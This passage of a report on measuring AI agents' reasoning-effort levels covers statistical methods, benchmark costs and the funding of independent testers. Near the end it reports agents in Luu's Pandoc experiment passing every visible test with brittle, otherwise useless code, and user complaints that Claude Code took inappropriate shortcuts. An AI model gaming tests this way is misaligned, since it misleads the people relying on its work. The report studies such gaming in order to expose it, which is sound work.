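A pass/fail grade treats a near miss and a hopeless attempt as the same. We can calculate how much information this loses if the quality of an agent's work varies between runs in a bell curve and effort shifts the whole curve slightly. When half the runs pass, a tester needs 1.57 times as many runs to measure the shift as precisely with pass/fail grades as with quality scores. When 90% pass, the tester needs 2.9 times as many.

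These savings require a score that measures what users care about. A program that passes nine of ten tests may be as useless as one that passes none, so higher effort could raise the average score without producing more working programs. Scores can also be too close to the maximum to show much improvement, as in Mehta's study, where the number of flawless first attempts showed the effect of effort much more clearly.

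A finer score also doesn't remove grading errors. Basedash grades its agent's answers on a scale, but it calculated that its benchmark could only detect differences of about 10 points, while most of its changes were worth 1 to 3. One problem was a rule that rejected any answer that named a certain discount policy. The correct answer was that the policy had not been violated, so correct answers that named it always failed. After fixing such rules and comparing results task by task, the company could tell that a cheaper model was worse by 7.3 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 14.6.

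### One trend instead of ten comparisons

Effort levels have an order, which pairwise tests ignore. A tester can instead fit a straight line through the scores and test whether it slopes upwards. For five levels, with x running from −2 for the lowest to 2 for the highest, the average gain per level is

slope = Σ (x × score) / 10

The trend test is a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If the score rises steadily with effort, it needs less than half as many runs as comparing the lowest and highest levels with a correction for all ten pairs of levels. But a tester who only wants to know whether the highest level beats the lowest is better off running only those two, because the three levels in between add too little information to justify their cost.

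GPT-5.6 Luna's results on Terminal-Bench show the benefit of fitting a slope across all effort levels. In the data from Sun and colleagues, its pass rate rose from 49.4% at low effort to 52.8%, 62.9% and finally 70.8% at xhigh. No increase from one level to the next is statistically significant after correction for the six possible pairwise comparisons. But the fitted slope is 7.4 percentage points per level, with a standard error of about 1.6, so the upward trend is very unlikely to be due to chance.

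A straight line can miss a bend in the curve. If the true pass rates at three levels were 60%, 70% and 60%, the slope would be zero, and estimating it from more runs would not show that the middle level was best. Kimi K3's results also peaked at the middle level, with 77.5% at low, 80.9% at high and 73.0% at max. A tester can also test for a bend by comparing the middle level with the average of the other two. For Kimi K3 the difference is 5.7 points with a standard error of about 4, so the bend may be noise.

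The line can also mislead when most of the gain comes between two adjacent levels. In the laboratory tasks of Weston and colleagues, most of Opus 5.5's improvement came between high and xhigh. A fitted line would correctly show that effort helped, but it would also show a steady gain from each level to the next. The spacing of the levels is also arbitrary, so the average number of tokens or dollars used at each level is often a better horizontal axis than the level's position in the list.

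### Borrowing from other tasks and models

Hierarchical models treat related results as similar but not identical, and estimate from the data how similar they are. They pull each noisy result towards the group average. Shen and colleagues use one to pool information across tasks, so they don't treat a task as certain to pass just because it passed all of its few pilot runs.

The same approach works across AI models. The eight models that Sun and colleagues tested on Terminal-Bench gained an average of 8.6 points between their lowest and highest levels, and the individual gains had a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Noise alone would give about 5, so the true gains probably have a standard deviation of about √(8.8² − 5²), or 7.2 points. The estimate for each model is then

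estimate = 8.6 + B × (measured gain − 8.6), where B = 7.2² / (7.2² + 5²) ≈ 0.67

Luna's estimated gain falls from 21.3 points to about 17, and Kimi K3's estimated loss of 4.5 points becomes roughly zero. The standard error of each estimate drops from 5 points to about 4, a reduction that would otherwise require about 50% more runs.

Pooling makes the estimates better on average but can make an individual one worse. If max effort really harms Kimi K3, pooling understates the harm because the other seven models didn't show it. Eight models is also a small sample for estimating how much true gains vary. GLM-5.2 had no low setting, so its gain covers a narrower range than the others. The pooled figure is a reasonable starting guess for an untested model. For a decision about a particular model, the tester should report the unpooled result alongside the pooled one.

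### Stopping early

Some experiments give a clear answer long before they end, and stopping then saves money. But the usual 5% risk of a false positive applies only if the tester looks at the results once.

Suppose higher effort makes no difference, and a tester compares two effort levels in ten planned batches of 20 new tasks. After three batches, the higher level has, by chance, solved ten tasks that the lower level failed and failed two that the lower level solved. McNemar's test gives p = 0.04, so the tester stops and reports a gain of 13 percentage points. If the tester had run all ten batches, those counts might have ended at 22 and 18, a difference of 2 percentage points over 200 tasks.

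If we simulate many experiments with no true effect and normally distributed results, and stop each one at the first significant difference, the share of false positives rises with the number of checks:

| Equally spaced checks | False positives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Medical statisticians solved this problem decades ago with stricter thresholds. For five checks, Pocock's method requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors at each check instead of 1.96, which brings the false positives back to 5%. An experiment that runs to the end needs about 23% more runs than one with a single check, but a large effect will usually end it much sooner. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires 4.56 standard errors at the first check and only 2.04 at the last. Experiments that use it rarely stop very early, but those that run to the end need only about 3% more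 runs than one with a single check. Both methods require the tester to plan the checks in advance. Cheng and colleagues point to other methods whose intervals are wider but stay valid as results come in.

Even with a proper threshold, an experiment that stops early tends to overstate the gain, because it stops when the measured difference happens to be high. Checking agent results as they arrive also skews the comparison, because the quick runs at high effort finish before the long ones. Each check should therefore wait until every run in the batch has finished at both effort levels.

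*EarlyEval* (2026) stops an agent's run early, once further work seems unlikely to change the result, and predicts that result from the steps so far. This is risky when comparing effort levels. If the predictor has learned from other agents that long, slow attempts usually fail, it may cut off high-effort runs that would have succeeded late.

### Decisions that need no ranking

Users who can check an agent's work don't always need to know which effort level is best. They can try a cheap level first and use an expensive one only if the check fails. Sun and colleagues call this laddering. In their version, the agent starts at its lowest effort level and, if it fails, makes one new attempt at the highest. They calculated the results from existing runs and counted the cost of both attempts.

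On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% with xhigh alone to 88.6% with laddering, and the cost fell by 17.4%. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3%, and its cost fell by 30.5%. Laddering counts a task as solved if either attempt succeeds, so it necessarily matched or beat the highest level for all eight models on every benchmark. It saves money only if the low-effort attempts cost less than the high-effort runs they make unnecessary. On Terminal-Bench, it raised the cost for four of the eight models, including by 88% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

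A second attempt would help at any effort level, so Sun and colleagues also used DeepSWE's repeated runs to compare laddering with retries at the same level. The table shows the success rate and the average cost per task. The top level is xhigh for every model except GLM-5.2, which starts at high and goes up to max.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
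| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Laddering solved more tasks than two low-effort attempts for every model, so its benefit doesn't come only from having a second try. Two attempts at the top effort level solved even more, but each additional success costs about $0.90 with Luna, $73 with Sol and $127 with Sonnet 5, so whether they are worth it depends on the model.

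These calculations checked answers with the benchmark's own grader, which users don't have. Weinberger and Hozez preregistered a rule that escalated on evidence of difficulty instead, and simulated it on their recorded runs of 25 hard bugs. The rule escalated on 64 to 68% of the tasks and brought no benefit. With Sonnet 5 it did about as well as always using xhigh effort, and with Opus 5 it did worse than always using low effort. Opus 5 had solved 17 of the 25 bugs at low effort, so at least half of its escalations were on tasks it had already solved.

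Letting models choose their own effort level didn't work well either. Sun and colleagues asked models to pick a level from the task description before starting, and the choices were not consistently better than random.

Another policy is to make several attempts and keep one that passes the check, so that the success rate is pass@k instead of pass@1. This can succeed more often, for less money, than a single run at the highest effort level. A single run of Sol at max on DeepSWE costs about $8.40 and succeeds about 73% of the time. Based on the table, up to two attempts at xhigh would cost $6.04 and succeed 80% of the time, if the user can recognize a success.

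Repeated attempts increase the risk that a flawed check will accept a bad solution. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the user's tests wrongly accept 10% of bad solutions. With one attempt, the chance of accepting a bad solution is 9.5%. If the agent retries until a solution passes, up to ten attempts in total, that chance rises to 52%. Before relying on retries or laddering, a user should inspect a sample of accepted solutions by hand, especially on tasks that took many attempts.

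## Who should pay for independent measurement

Few customers can justify spending $17,400 to compare two effort levels, because a customer has to run thousands of tasks before the savings cover the test. But every customer of the model could use the result. If 1,000 customers each ran the comparison, they would spend $17.4 million to learn the same thing, and if they all waited for someone else to run it, nobody would learn it. The provider sells to all of them, so it could pay for the test once and recover the cost through its prices.

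Providers are also responsible for much of the uncertainty. They decide how much work "high" means, which level is the default and what a token costs. They also have a financial stake in which level people choose, because higher effort brings in more money from customers who pay by the token, while lower effort reduces the cost of serving subscribers who pay a flat fee. Customers therefore have good reason to want independent measurements before taking a provider's advice about effort.

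Testing a model costs its provider less than it costs outsiders, because the provider pays only to run the model, while outsiders pay the list price. If running the model cost 40% of the list price, for example, the $17,400 comparison would cost the provider about $7,000.

Some of the data already exists. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) explains that the company sets its effort levels by choosing points along a curve relating performance to computation. To choose those points, Anthropic must have measured performance at different amounts of computation, but customers mostly see the names of the levels.

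Customers can't tell from their own records how much a model reasoned. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls and concluded that Claude's reasoning had become much shallower since February, according to VentureBeat. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News that an update had hidden the reasoning from users, so it was missing from stored transcripts, which had probably affected her analysis. He also confirmed that Anthropic had changed how the model decides how long to think and had lowered the default effort level. Only Anthropic could compare the actual amount of reasoning before and after these changes.

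### How providers could pay

The simplest option is for providers to give testers free credits, which cost a provider less than they are worth to the tester. But one company's credits don't pay for tests of another company's models, or for the people who write tasks and check graders. Sun and colleagues tested eight models, and would have needed credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud host that ran the open-weight models to cover them all. A provider can also stop giving credits to a tester whose results it dislikes.

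A tester can spend an unrestricted grant from a model provider on anything, including competitors' models, new tasks and staff. The tester can also use the money to buy access under another name, whereas credits usually go to an account the provider can identify. But the tester still depends on the provider for the next grant.

A pooled fund would weaken that dependence. Several providers would pay into it, and a separate organization would choose the testers. With $1 million a year, it could buy about 57 comparisons like the $17,400 one, or six full sweeps of three models at five effort levels. Under one proposal, nonprofit auditors would take money from AI companies, governments and other donors without relying on any single funder, and no company would have a seat on their boards. Companies would submit each model at least a week before its release, and the auditors would commit in advance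 to publishing the results.

The cheapest option is for providers to publish the results of runs they have already done. A useful record of each run would include the task, effort level, model and harness versions, result, tokens used, cost and any limit the agent reached. Sun and colleagues and Together AI have already used DeepSWE's published runs for new analyses.

Outsiders would have to check a provider's figures by repeating some of the runs. Suppose a provider published 13 runs per task at high and max effort on DeepSWE. One independent pass at both levels would cost about $1,340 and reliably expose a score inflated by 9 points. Four passes would cost about $5,400 and reliably expose a score inflated by 5 points. Repeating runs wouldn't reveal whether the provider had left out benchmarks on which its model did badly.

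### What providers do now

Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, wrote on Hacker News in January 2026 (as ofirpress) that testers can ask the leading developers for free credits, but that "usually they'll only agree to that once your benchmark is pretty popular". He was answering someone who couldn't afford enough runs for a fair comparison. That person had already asked the companies and called the situation a chicken-and-egg problem, because a benchmark needs results to become popular.

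Developers pay for many runs of their own, but they change the method from one release to the next. The table shows how they produced their published scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Models | Passes averaged | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | reasoning apparently off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | reasoning on |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | 5 | maximum effort |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini onwards | 4 | 477 of the 500 tasks |
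| Gemini 3 | 10 | apparently all 500 tasks |

The number of passes matters less than the other differences. If a single pass has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, averaging 5 passes gives a standard error of 0.7 points, and averaging 25 gives 0.3 points. But Anthropic also switched reasoning on between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so part of any improvement may have come from the extra reasoning rather than the new model.

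These numbers also show how much testing a developer can afford. Running all 500 tasks 25 times would take 12,500 runs for one published score, more than half as many as the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard took. With 25 passes at each of two effort levels, a developer could reliably detect a 1.2-point difference between the two levels on those tasks.

Independent organizations offer more consistent methods. Epoch AI reports its own runs on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, using the 484 tasks it has validated on its machines. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tests all models on SWE-Bench Pro with the same setup, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run from Princeton University, publishes the cost beside each score. Its *Claude Code* page lists four models on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research. The most expensive,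 Claude Opus 4.1, cost $332 and scored 42%, while Opus 4.5 cost $87 and scored 78%.

### What Anthropic's tests and its users noticed

Anthropic changed the default effort level in Claude Code twice in the spring of 2026, and customers' impressions of the first change differed from the company's test results. Claude Opus 4.6 was released in Claude Code that February with high effort as the default. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort produced "slightly lower intelligence" with much less delay on most tasks. On March 4, the company made medium the default and announced the change in a message inside the program.

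Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Fortune (2026) described many developers' complaints that the model ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work. In the discussion below bcherny's post, one user wrote that they noticed the new default only when output quality "nosedived", and that fixing the damage took perhaps a day. If 65 people each lost a day of work at the average US wage, their combined loss would equal the $17,400 cost of the comparison.

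Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, but most users stayed at medium, so it restored high as the default on April 7.

The company's tests and the users' complaints could both be accurate, because a small average loss can include large losses on difficult tasks, and people with difficult tasks were probably more likely to complain. The many users who stayed at medium may have been satisfied, or they may never have thought about the setting. Anthropic didn't say how large the measured loss was, so outsiders can't judge whether its tests missed something or its users cared more about a small loss than it expected.

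Two other faults add to the confusion. From March 26 to April 10, once a session had been idle for more than an hour, a bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own staff did not catch it. Then, from April 16 to 20, an instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but one test in a broader set that Anthropic used later showed a 3% drop.

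The complaints turned out to be "grounded in real problems", as Willison (2026) put it. But users couldn't tell the causes apart, and some of their evidence was poor. VentureBeat reports that BridgeMind, which runs its own benchmark, claimed in a widely shared post that Opus 4.6 had lost 15 points. The first test used six tasks and the second used 30. On the six tasks in both, the score fell by 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another theory, that people had become used to the model and noticed its flaws more.

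Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions and to introduce riskier changes gradually, but it didn't promise to publish the test results.

### A daily test on a $200 subscription

An independent tester could in principle have caught these problems. Marginlab, which describes itself as having "no affiliation to frontier model providers" (quoted in Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*), runs Claude Code every day on 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. It uses the latest public version of the program, so it tests what customers get, including the default settings.

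The tracker is too small to notice most changes quickly. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the change in pass rate that counts as statistically significant:

| Period | Runs | Significant change |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.8 points |
| One week | 350 | 4.8 points |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points |

The length limit was in place for four days, or about 200 runs, so only a drop of about 7 points or more would have been significant. The medium default lasted 34 days, long enough for a drop of a little over 2 points to be significant, but by then users had been complaining for weeks. The tracker's results also couldn't have shown whether the effort level or the bug was responsible. Separating the two would require a second series of runs with effort fixed at high, which would double the work.

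Press criticized the tracker for running only 50 tasks once a day. He would use 300 tasks and run them five or ten times a day, partly because busy servers can affect the results. Other commenters replied that customers have to use those busy servers too, so a tracker should measure their effect. Running the tests at several times of day would serve both purposes.

The tracker's makers estimated that their 50 daily runs would cost $100 to $150 at list prices, so they used a $200 monthly subscription instead. At the same price per run, Press's version would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day, or $1.1 million to $3.3 million a year. A volunteer couldn't pay that, but it would be a modest expense for a company with millions of customers.

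If the tracker uses the same 50 tasks every day, a cheaper improvement is to compare each task with its own past results. This could reduce the daily threshold from 13.8 points to about 9, but the tracker would still miss a 3-point drop. A useful daily warning therefore needs more runs, which somebody has to pay for.

### Can a tester criticize its funder?

When a commenter suggested that Anthropic give credits to the tracker, another predicted that people would then call the results "paid for" by Anthropic. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion between benchmark creators and model developers among the weaknesses of current testing, and warns that developers can choose to report only the tasks that suit their models.

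FrontierMath shows how funding can damage trust even without evidence of cheating. OpenAI funded this mathematics benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI, which built it, disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch kept a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see.

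Epoch later tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. The two tests may have used different amounts of computation and different problems, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's score was wrong. But Epoch's report shows that a tester can publish an unwelcome result about its funder. The main failure was the late disclosure. A rule could prevent this by requiring testers to name their funders and describe what each funder can see.

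A pooled fund with fixed contributions protects independence better than disclosure does, because a provider can't punish one tester by withholding money. Testers can also commit to their tasks, analysis and publication date before they see any results. Neither measure prevents a tester from being too lenient with the whole industry, so some of the money should come from outside it.

### Recognizing the tester

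A provider that gives a tester free credits knows which account belongs to the tester. It could give that account faster servers or let the model reason for longer at the same effort level. No public evidence shows that a provider has done either to improve its results in an effort comparison. One commenter in the ofirpress discussion pointed to a precedent in computer graphics, where manufacturers programmed their software to recognize popular speed tests.

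Artificial Analysis guards against this with what it calls a mystery shopper policy. George Cameron, one of its founders, said on the podcast Latent Space that the firm registers accounts outside its own domain and runs its tests through them. It tells developers about the policy, so they know that special treatment could be exposed. According to the episode page, the policy is meant to stop them from serving the firm a different model than they serve the public.

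Anonymous tests have to be bought with real money, because a provider can trace its own credits. A tester could still do most runs with credits and buy a smaller number anonymously for comparison. Token counts suit this comparison because extra reasoning shows up in them sooner than in pass rates. If token use varies between identical agent runs as much as it did in the mathematics test by Chen and colleagues, running 113 tasks once on each account would reliably reveal a difference of about 11% in token counts.

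This check works only if the provider can't recognize the tasks. A provider could spot the same 50 public problems arriving every morning, whatever the name on the account. An outside company could run the model on its own servers instead, but it would then miss faults in the service that customers use.

### Tuning to the test

A provider that funds a benchmark, or knows it well, can train its models for the benchmark's tasks. Scores then rise faster than the models improve at other work. A common defence is to keep some tasks secret. Wohnig and colleagues propose secret tasks that testers run in a sealed environment and replace regularly. After each round, the testers would publish the retired tasks and never score models on them again.

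A small experiment by Luu shows how much difference hidden tests can make. He asked agents to recreate Pandoc, a document converter, and gave them a set of tests. Several agents passed every visible test with brittle code that was useless for anything else. When he told them that he would also grade their work with hidden tests, none passed all the visible tests on the first attempt, but they did much better on the hidden ones. Hidden tests expose gaming whether an agent does it during a task, as here, or a provider does it during training.

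Scores on private tasks are harder to interpret when those tasks differ from the public ones in other ways. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro and 51.5% on a private part taken from commercial software. The gap could exist because the model was trained on the public tasks or because the private tasks are harder.

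Keeping tasks secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro only because it could read them. Publishing retired tasks lets outsiders check them, but only after people have used the scores. Tuning is a smaller problem for comparisons of effort levels than for rankings of models, because the same trained model is tested at every level. But tuning can still hide a gain from higher effort if the model has learned the answers so well that low effort is enough.

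### Why not test on your own work?

Some users doubt that better benchmarks would help them. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu looks at why GPT-5.5 scored 67% on DeepSWE and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54%, both at xhigh effort. The two models tied on 34 of the 113 tasks, while GPT-5.5 did better on 57 and Opus on 22. Only four of the 79 tasks with different results used Rust, the only language in the benchmark for which Luu often uses agents on difficult work. He found about one task that resembled anything he had done in the past year, and concluded that he could learn nothing from the overall score.

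Code may also pass a benchmark's tests without being good enough for a project to accept. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 code changes written by AI (METR, 2026). The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that had passed the automatic tests.

A team that tests on its own work avoids irrelevant tasks, but small differences are no easier to detect. The team would need about as many runs as a public benchmark does, and would also have to write its own graders. It would quickly find out if low effort failed on most of its tasks, but it could easily miss a 3-point gain from max effort.

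Published results for each task can make a user's own tests more useful. Luu could look for relevant tasks only because DeepSWE publishes more than its averages. A user could likewise compare effort levels on just the relevant tasks, such as long ones in one programming language. There may be too few such tasks for a firm answer, but the results can suggest which two levels to try on real work.

### Money from elsewhere

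Governments and charities don't sell reasoning effort, so their funding avoids the main conflict of interest. Simple tests can be cheap to fund. A small team created a Spanish-language benchmark of 105 mathematics problems for about $2,040, excluding salaries, of which only $290 went on computing and similar costs. Agent tests cost far more, and when testers pay list prices, much of a charity's donation goes to the companies whose models are being tested. Donations could fund more testing if providers sold researchers access at cost.

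Public money is a good source of funding for safety evaluations, but it is less likely to pay for ordinary advice to customers. AISI, for example, studies whether models could carry out cyberattacks, which matters more to a government than whether xhigh effort is worth paying for on routine bug fixes.

Car crash testing is a popular model for independent auditors. Euro NCAP has published safety ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings help sell cars. AI companies might also volunteer for independent testing if large customers asked for the results before signing contracts.

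The comparison with cars fails after the sale, because a car keeps the same brakes and body while a provider can change an AI product at any time. All three of Anthropic's changes affected Claude Code and related products, but not the programming interface that auditors would probably test. An auditor who tested Opus 4.6 before its release would have missed all three. AI auditors would need to keep testing the finished product, which makes steady funding more important.

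Financial auditing could be a model for this funding. After a series of corporate scandals, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to supervise auditors. Listed companies and brokers must pay fees to fund the board, so a company can't withdraw its funding because it dislikes a finding. A similar fee on AI providers would make a pooled fund permanent, but it would require a law.

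Independent testers can also earn money from an audience. Jonathan Benson makes a living testing car tyres in detail. He found that all-season tyres grip dry roads better than winter tyres at temperatures down to freezing, although many people believe the opposite. Luu doubts this would work for coding agents. He describes a popular programming channel that spent a few minutes on a supposed money-saving technique and declared it worked. Spending even 15 minutes on careful testing would probably have earned the channel less than making another video. Tyre results also stay useful for years, while a comparison of effort levels may be out of date in months.

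Developers already pay for some kinds of measurement. Arena, a website where about 5 million people a month compare answers from AI models, sells its rankings and analysis to the companies it ranks. Asplund estimates in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, up from $30 million in 2025. Arena has the same conflict of interest as any tester paid by the companies it tests, and its votes measure which answers people prefer, not whether an agent finished a job. But 1% of Arena's annualized revenue would pay for 57 comparisons of high and max effort.
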